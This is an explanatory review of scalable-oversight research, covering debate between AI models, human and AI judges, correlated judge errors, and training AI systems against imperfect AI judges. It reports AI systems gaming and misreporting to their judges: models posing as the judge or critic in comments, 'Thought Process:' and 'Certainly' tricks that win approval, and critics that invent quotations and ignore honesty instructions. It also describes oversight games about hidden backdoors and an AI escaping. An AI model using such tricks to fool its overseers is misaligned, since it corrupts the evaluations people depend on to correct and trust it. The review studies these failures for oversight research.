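A judge has more to gain from an honest critic when the critic is much stronger, but that gap in ability is dangerous when the stronger AI is trying to win. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games in which one model tries to get past another acting as overseer. In Debate, the overseer judges two models arguing opposite sides. In Mafia, a group of players must identify the one secretly working against them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects programs for hidden malicious behaviour, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

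They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer has rating *G* in a game and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated equal to its opponent wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one in eleven. Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' replies. Engels and colleagues could therefore estimate how quickly skill at each side of a game rises with general ability.

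In Debate, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at winning as debaters, so greater capability favoured the overseer. In Backdoor Code, it favoured the attacker because stronger models produced more working backdoors, although each one was no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues used these trends to predict how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general rating, the predicted chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These chances generally fell as the gap widened.

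Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time. An overseer acting at random in the other three games would almost never win, so debate's much higher figure doesn't by itself show that it is safer. All four figures are also extrapolations, since the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points and Engels and colleagues never observed a chain of overseers in operation.

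### What model judges can tell us about people

Khan and colleagues tested human and AI judges under the same protocols. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The three conditions ranked in the same order for both groups, but the AI results overstated debate's advantage over consultancy, which was 22 points for AI judges and 10 for people. The AI judges also had strong biases based on an argument's position and length, which the researchers reduced by running each debate in both orders and limiting its length.

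Elasky and colleagues used no human judges, so the size of the gains they found is a poor guide to how much a critic would help people. Their first condition is more likely to hold for people, since a person also has little to learn from a critic who is no better than they are at spotting errors, unless the critic spots different ones.

It is less certain whether people stop checking once a critic speaks. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, much as gpt-oss-20B ignored the warning about zero. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could reply, which a model judge in a fixed format cannot do. People also get tired and have reasons to save time, so a critic might reduce their checking more than it reduced the models', though a person reviewing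 code can check it by running it.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic against the judge on a small set of answers with known labels before relying on debate. The same test would work with human judges. However, a human judge can reach a correct verdict by either checking the critic's claims or deferring to them, so finding out which happened would require recording what the judge does before deciding.

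## People with false beliefs judging a debate

A critic can help a judge who has overlooked something, but a judge who believes something false is harder to help because the belief produces systematic errors. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will get many questions about them wrong, and may distrust a debater who says they have existed.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct judges who hold false beliefs. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when they read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% when they questioned a single consultant. Among AI judges, changes in accuracy ranged from clear gains to large losses. The human gain from debate is probably real but smaller than those figures suggest. People who began with a false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

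### Ten topics and two starting beliefs

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. Each topic has one general claim, such as that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound. One question about these aircraft concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the technology was not viable. Someone who doubts that such aircraft exist will tend to prefer the false answer, though the doubt only loosely predicts the choice. Before the experiment's main stage, people's answers matched their belief about the general claim about 67% of the time.

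Participants first said which version of the general claim they believed. They then answered one of the narrower questions, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and answered again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two answers over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers told participants not to look anything up. They dropped some responses at random when needed to balance people with true and false general beliefs.

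Each debater had to argue from the general claim that matched its answer. So the debater defending the false answer about American policy had to claim that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, while its opponent could cite Concorde. This rule kept the two sides from agreeing, but it also put the debater defending the false answer at a disadvantage. An AI free to choose its own falsehood might pick one that is harder to refute. Carro and colleagues also wrote the competing answers themselves, without having subject experts verify them.

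In the consultancy condition, a copy of the same model argued for an assigned answer. Other participants read a debate and then either answered a different question or discussed the debate with other people or with two AI judges. The study kept 507 of about 690 recruits, but the group sizes in its results tables add up to 493.

### Who changed their minds

The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

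| Condition and general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| **Debate, all** | **92** | **38** | **53** | **19** | **4** |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 29 | 28 | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| **Consultancy, all** | **80** | **41** | **39** | **16** | **18** |

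The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). However, only 38 of 92 answers were right before the debate, which is worse than guessing, so almost anything that reshuffled the answers would have raised the score. If everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, about 46 answers would have been right, and that gain alone is about half of the improvement. The final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%.

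A better test is whether judges who started out wrong changed their answers more often than those who started out right. After debate, 35% of those who had been wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%, so judges switched more often overall but were no more likely to do so when they were wrong. Some of the judges who started out right presumably knew the answer and had no reason to switch, which would exaggerate how well judges corrected their errors. But this should have affected the consultancy results too, and no such effect is visible there.

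The evidence for a difference between the two protocols is weaker than the headline result suggests. One group improved significantly and the other did not, but this does not establish that the groups differ. The final scores were 57.6% and 48.8%, a gap of about nine points with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +24. The debate group improved by 19 points more, but it started ten points lower and so had more room to rise.

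Two other groups in the study also read a debate and answered on their own before joining a discussion, so their answers can sharpen the estimate. After reading the debate, right answers rose from 66 to 80 among the 127 participants who later talked with other people, and from 53 to 57 among the 105 who later talked with AI judges. Adding these groups to the original 92 participants gives 157 right answers out of 324 before the debate and 190 after it. Accuracy therefore rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of ten percentage points instead of sixteen. With this many people, the final score is clearly above chance (the interval is about 53% to 64%), so debate did help, by a moderate amount.

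Most of the improvement in the original group came from people with false beliefs, who went from 9 right answers out of 45 to 20 (44%). They did not finish above 50% in any human condition, so the 57.6% accuracy after debate depends on the researchers having balanced the two groups. If four out of five judges had held the false belief and everyone had responded at the same rates, accuracy after debate would have been about 50%. An overseer choosing judges for a real question would not know which belief was false.

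Average confidence rose in both conditions, but it rose more after consultancy, where the increase was less justified. It went from 57 to 73 after consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly, and from 58 to 68 after debate.

### A different question on the same topic

If debate corrects a belief and not just one answer, people should also do better on related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking 89 participants a new question after the debate. For instance, someone who had read about American policy in the 1970s might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

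Before the debate, 50.6% answered their first question correctly. Afterwards, 58.4% answered a new question correctly, which is not significantly better than chance. The two questions could differ in difficulty, so the rise does not reliably measure learning.

The evidence for a lasting correction is that 58.4% of people were right about a related question, close to the 57.6% who were right about the question whose debate they had read. Carro and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the 95% interval for the difference (debated minus related) runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. Accuracy on related questions could therefore be up to 15 points higher than on the debated one, or as much as 13 points lower, which would put it below chance. The data fit complete transfer and no transfer about equally well.

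Requiring debaters to argue from the general claim also makes transfer easier. A reader who learns from the debate that Concorde carried passengers knows most of what they need to answer the question about the accident. A debate over an isolated detail would help much less with the next question.

### Sceptics judging claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had sorted judges by belief a year earlier. It recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In each session, either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim using scientific sources, or a single copy acted as consultant. Judges could ask questions in both formats. There were 448 sessions of each format, averaging about 11 minutes.

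Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The ten-point gap between the final scores was significant, so this is stronger evidence for debate's advantage than the smaller experiment by Carro and colleagues. The seven-point improvement with debate is also close to the ten-point improvement in their combined groups.

This was a milder test of false beliefs. Before the debates, the sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and the mainstream group 64.2%. General scepticism about the pandemic barely affected how well people judged particular claims. For example, a firm believer in masks could easily misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, people with false general beliefs started at 20% accuracy in the debate condition.

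Debate raised judges' accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. When the consultant argued for the wrong verdict to judges who had started with the right one, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept their verdict, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, but the difference among sceptics was not significant (p = 0.2).

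Debate's lead over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream views because consultancy harmed them, so those two figures don't show that debate works better on this group. A statistical model that allowed for each person judging several claims also found no reliable difference between the groups (p = 0.13).

People's confidence matched their accuracy more closely after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

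In the same experiment, among judges who began with confidence above 70, debate corrected 33% of the wrong answers and overturned 13% of the right ones. Consultancy corrected 42% of the wrong answers and overturned 27% of the right ones, though the difference in corrected answers could be due to chance.

### AI judges with and without an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges. Some judges received no belief and answered from what they already knew. Others received a true or false general belief, with instructions to answer from that perspective and revise it only if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The table gives accuracy before and after debate for the five commercial models.

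| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |

Debate helped the Claude Sonnet 4 judges that held true beliefs and hurt those that held false ones. Both changes were small and could be due to chance in this run, but the same pattern appeared when the model answered a different question after the debate (89% to 96% with a true belief, 15% to 6% with a false one) and in all seven panel experiments. The debate offered arguments for both sides, and the judges seem to have found more support in it for whatever they already believed.

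Consultancy did the opposite, as Claude judges with true beliefs fell from 92% to 75% and those with false beliefs rose from 11% to 21%. A consultant that is right half the time will pull anyone who trusts it toward 50%, whether they start above or below that. The averages after debate and consultancy were nearly the same (51% and 48%), although the judges behaved in opposite ways.

GPT-5.2 showed the same split as Claude, with much larger changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved whichever belief they had, so the study's title is too broad in denying that weaker AI models correct their judgments. The title also refers to improvement, not final accuracy. With no assigned belief, these five models finished with accuracy between 79% and 96%, far above the human judges. They probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could add little.

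The assigned beliefs are an uncertain substitute for real ones, especially since the final instructions told the judges not to draw on their general knowledge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used a similar method and got a very different result. The researchers gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 opinions of the human participants, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for people. The judges with personas were still imperfect copies of the participants, since they agreed with their human counterparts on 66% of the claims, where a coin toss would agree on 50%.

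Small models with downloadable weights did worst. Without an assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74% to 63%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 68% to 59% and Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%, although only Gemma's loss was statistically significant. Much of the loss came from a preference for whichever argument appeared first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. With such a judge, an overseer who ran each debate in only one order would get a verdict that depends heavily on that order. Claude Sonnet 4 had no such preference.

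### Keeping only the confident verdicts

An overseer can choose to act only on verdicts that judges give with high confidence. Carro and colleagues checked how accurate such verdicts were after a debate, using a pool of single human judges and people from the discussion groups. Of all verdicts, 61.3% were right. Of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74.0% were right. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, and 27.6% of the verdicts remained.

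The size of those groups implies that about 60 verdicts passed the higher threshold, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the mid-80s. The figures also imply that the other 72.4% of verdicts were right only about 56% of the time, and someone still has to decide those cases.

The method requires judges' confidence to track their accuracy, which is not guaranteed. Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate. Training debaters to win would also reward them for making judges confident, but the debaters in this experiment were not trained this way.

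When the judges are AIs, keeping only the most confident verdicts can increase the share of errors. Carro and colleagues measured how often a judge was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge whose confidence carried no information would score 50%. In the panel experiments, AI judges with true beliefs scored between 83% and 89% after the debate, but those with false beliefs scored between 10% and 37%. The judges' confidence followed the belief in their instructions, so the most confident verdicts from judges with false beliefs would have been mostly wrong.

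One option for the doubtful cases is to send them to a different judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried this with AI judges that mark answers against written criteria. They compared language models, which reason in text, with two classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted verdict. On the items where a classifier was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time for one classifier and 86.5% for the other, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Passing the classifier's uncertain verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the right answers to choose the threshold for passing them on.

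### When more judges help

If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right on 21.6% of questions and exactly two on 43.2%, so a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time.

The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) extends this result to larger groups. If independent judges are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. When judges are usually wrong, a larger group is less likely to reach a correct majority. For example, three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. A vote among people who mostly hold a false belief can therefore be less accurate than asking one of them.

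Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a model that shows how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting. Every question has its own difficulty, so the chance *q* that a judge gets it right varies from one question to the next. Its average is *p*, the judges' overall accuracy. The more *q* varies, the more the judges tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The model describes *q* with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1:

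*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), where *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1.

Here *ρ* is the correlation between judges' errors, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. Once *q* is fixed for a question, the model treats the votes as independent. Averaging the majority's chance of being right over all values of *q* gives the accuracy of the panel. For three judges, this works out as

*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) × (1 − *ρ*)² / (1 + *ρ*).

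The middle term is the gain from independent voting. The last fraction is the share of that gain left when votes are correlated, and it shrinks quickly.

| Correlation between errors (*ρ*) | Accuracy of three judges who are each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% |
| 0.2 | 62.6% |
| 0.5 | 60.8% |
| 0.7 | 60.3% |
| 1 | 60.0% |

Yang and colleagues measured the correlation by asking the same AI model for several verdicts on each item, and found that the model mostly repeated its mistakes. On a test of choosing the better of two responses, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on this test, and those from the corrected model by 0.8.

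Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Adding any number of similar judges could never bring it above about 2.6.

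The nine-member panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine members agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Across four datasets, the best stable method of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task, so human errors seem less correlated. But the test treats the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. If most of them share a misconception, the test counts it as correct rather than as a correlated error. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how independent judges would remain if they shared a false belief.

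### Voting and discussion among people

Carro and colleagues retrospectively put participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority verdict. Before the debate, 31 groups had the right answer (43.1%), and afterwards 45 did (62.5%). When they weighted each vote by the participant's stated confidence, the number of correct groups rose from 33 (45.8%) to 47 (65.3%).

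Both improvements are significant, and these were the highest final scores in the human experiments. However, confidence weighting's total was only two groups higher than the majority vote's, and both methods gained 14 groups. These groups also came from participants who appear elsewhere in the study, so the result does not independently replicate the benefit of debate.

The experiment had only 72 panels, too few to show whether voting itself improved accuracy or to measure how independent people's judgments remain after they read the same arguments. After the debate, individual judges in the groups that supplied these panels were right 58.6% of the time. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 62.8% by majority vote, which is almost exactly what the panels scored. But the 95% interval for the panels' score runs from about 51% to 74%, so the result would also fit judges whose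 errors were completely correlated, in which case voting would add nothing.

The composition of a panel mattered more than the voting rule. Three judges could correct a mistake made by one of them, but not a mistake shared by two. Under a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3% for panels in which most members held the true general belief, and from 19.4% to 41.7% for panels in which most held a false one.

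Discussing the debate afterward did not noticeably improve people's accuracy. In one condition, small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An overseer who treated confidence as a sign of accuracy would therefore trust the verdicts more after the discussion, even though they were no more accurate. People who instead talked with two AI judges, one arguing for each answer, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of three people out of 105.

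### Panels of AI judges

Debate also failed to help AI panels when most of their members shared a false belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that decided by vote, those with two members who held a false belief were right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. Panels in which most members held a true belief improved from 88.9% to 95.5%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any protocol, because the extra copies had the same split of beliefs.

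Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Part of the fall may be due to scoring, because the researchers counted the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. But judges also gave way to the majority more often. Judges left in the minority after the debate changed their answers in 54% of cases, compared with 25% without the requirement. For judges in the majority, the rates were 5% with the requirement and 8% without it.

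Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive in these discussions. In panels of three copies without a consensus rule, minority judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while those with a false belief switched to it 18% of the time. The difference was not significant, so conformity to the majority is the better-supported explanation.

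Discussion helped mixed panels, which drew on five models from three companies and gave each judge a different demographic profile. In mixed panels of seven, it raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas accuracy among seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority of a mixed panel corrected themselves in 28% of cases when they were wrong, and gave in to the majority in only 11% of cases when they were right.

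Mixed panels also started out more accurate, partly because some of their members held less firmly to the beliefs in their instructions. The experiment varied the models and the profiles together, so we can't tell which made discussion useful. It also didn't test whether mixed panels do better when they simply vote. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers and still made many of the same mistakes, so using different models doesn't guarantee that a panel will catch an error.

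## Training an AI against a judge that makes errors

When a judge wrongly accepts an answer, the error usually affects only that answer. But if a developer uses the judge's verdicts as rewards, training makes the AI more likely to give the kinds of answers the judge accepted, including those it accepted wrongly. A mistake the judge rarely made, because few answers triggered it, can then become common.

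In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to each question. The judge scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of questions, this amounts to a search for whatever the judge approves of.

### Random and systematic errors in a reward

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors are random. Right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3. The policy learns more slowly than it would from a perfect judge, but it has no reason to prefer one kind of wrong answer to another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, express the remaining signal as

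*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected),

which is 0.6 here. In one experiment they review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Tolerance varies, though, and another model's training collapsed when 30% were reversed.

A judge's errors can also be systematic. If it accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase, the policy learns to use that phrase, because such answers earn a reward of 1, more than an honest attempt does. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors like this to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word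 "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%. The model could add "Certainly" to a sound calculation, but to use "python" it wrote a program that it could not run and made up the output.

The judge's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the true one. When Egashira and colleagues halved that range to cover only one side, the checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but the policy ended up less accurate because it learned to miss in that direction. Some errors never spread. If a phrase was rare and usually came with wrong answers, the policy tended to drop it before learning that it earned reward.

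Asking the same judge several times and averaging the verdicts reduces only random error. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.9 whether the judge votes once or eight times. Averaging eight independent votes cuts the standard deviation of that reward from 0.30 to 0.11, so training rewards the wrong answer more consistently. A panel of different judges could help if they made different mistakes. Methods exist for combining judges whose errors are correlated, but Gupta and Joshi found no tests of them that used the combined verdict as a training reward.

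Real AI judges have weaknesses as crude as the artificial ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that superficial patterns can make a judge approve an answer with no content. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Developers can retrain a judge to reject known tricks, and Gupta and Joshi describe a case where this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search then found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

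Other hacked answers contain no trick that a filter could remove. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems. The share of a model's answers that one judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The strongest judge Wang used accepted a solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

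### A mathematics experiment with a weaker judge

Adding a critic that can point out such mistakes may help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether this help lasts through training. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out competition problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the policy for most of the training.

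In the baseline, a proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, the judge also reads a critique of the solution. The same policy is trained as both proposer and critic. The judge gives eight separate verdicts. The proposer's reward is the share that accept the solution, and the critic's reward is the share that reject it, so if six accept it, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critics in the earlier experiments without training did not gain from every rejection in this way. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the policy for matching them.

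The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the truth on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 |

The numerator multiplies the two kinds of correct verdict and subtracts the product of the two kinds of error. The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

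(63 × 18 − 12 × 7) / √(70 × 30 × 75 × 25) = 1,050 / 1,984 ≈ 0.53.

If the proposer then learned to disguise its mistakes, the judge might accept 67 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy would fall only from 81% to 73%, but the coefficient would drop from 0.53 to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling coefficient as the sign of judge hacking.

Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The judge's approval kept rising while the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

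With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The true-answer run shows roughly what a perfect judge would have achieved. Debate's share of the possible improvement is therefore

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

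This percentage depends heavily on the 77.3%, which comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered about 57% of the gap if that run had peaked one point lower, and about 37% if it had peaked one point higher. The 2.1-point gain rests on four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

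Debate's lasting accuracy matters more than its higher peak. Developers can see when accuracy peaks only if they have the true answers, and then they would not need the judge. Without those answers, they would probably train past the peak, where the baseline's accuracy falls but debate's does not. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find a way to fool the judge, so slower training may partly explain why debate stays accurate.

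Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap between performance on training problems and on new ones much more when the reward came from true answers than when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on all of them, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a few hackable questions in a training set could affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

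### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer quickly hacked this judge. One critique slowed the decline in the proposer's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With both, the proposer came close to the accuracy it reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge, because one critique already kept its verdicts stable.

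In the earlier experiments without training, where critics gained nothing by lying, later speeches added almost nothing. Here, the critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, so the proposer's reply had false claims to correct. The rebuttals were not carefully argued, and they used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it read them.

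In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) also found that extra rounds reduced judge hacking. They imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the ones that scored best. Improving only the proposer this way, against a fixed critic, worked almost as well as improving both. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics were no better than no critic. Selection can only find behaviour that the original model already produces fairly often, whereas training can build up tricks that were almost absent at the start. A fixed critic may therefore cope with selected outputs but fail against a trained proposer.

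It is also unclear whether a judge's own ability matters more than its ability relative to the policy. Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Across Wang's 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less often by the end of training. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if relative ability mattered more. But nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy, and 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations.

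### Critics that hack the judge

A critic that is rewarded for every rejection can also win by exploiting the judge. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques. The critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They solved this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words, the critic still used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

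Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to attack. Rewards also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it still reached about the same peak accuracy as before during training.

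A short limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether or not the solution was right. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for its own verdicts. So the critic could learn to recognise the errors but had difficulty convincing this judge.

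In a post introducing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. This argument holds as long as the critic's dishonesty does not distort the proposer's reward.

Debate training can make a proposer more accurate while the judge becomes less accurate. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout, and both debate versions beat training without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in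 the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. A stronger judge's accuracy also fell in this way, but more slowly.

The proposer could still improve because its training compares several answers to the same question. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and the critic's tactics cut the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 40% for right answers and from 50% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge's accuracy drops from 78% to 55%, but the average reward for a right answer is still 0.3 higher than for a wrong one, compared with 0.4 before. The proposer would stop learning only if the critic's tactics made the judge accept right and wrong answers at the same rate.

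| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Room for critiques | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens per turn, a little under 600 words |
| Last word | Critic, or proposer when there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rises, then falls | Rises |
| Judge with a critic | Stays stable for much longer | Rejects more and more right answers |
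| Evidence for the main comparison | Several runs per method | One random seed |

The results most likely differ because the studies gave critiques different amounts of space, since Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of hacking until they limited that space. Giving the critic the last word cannot fully explain the difference, because Kenton and colleagues also did this in their main experiment. Another difference, they think, is that Wells and colleagues' policy was already so good at these problems that the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. No experiment has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

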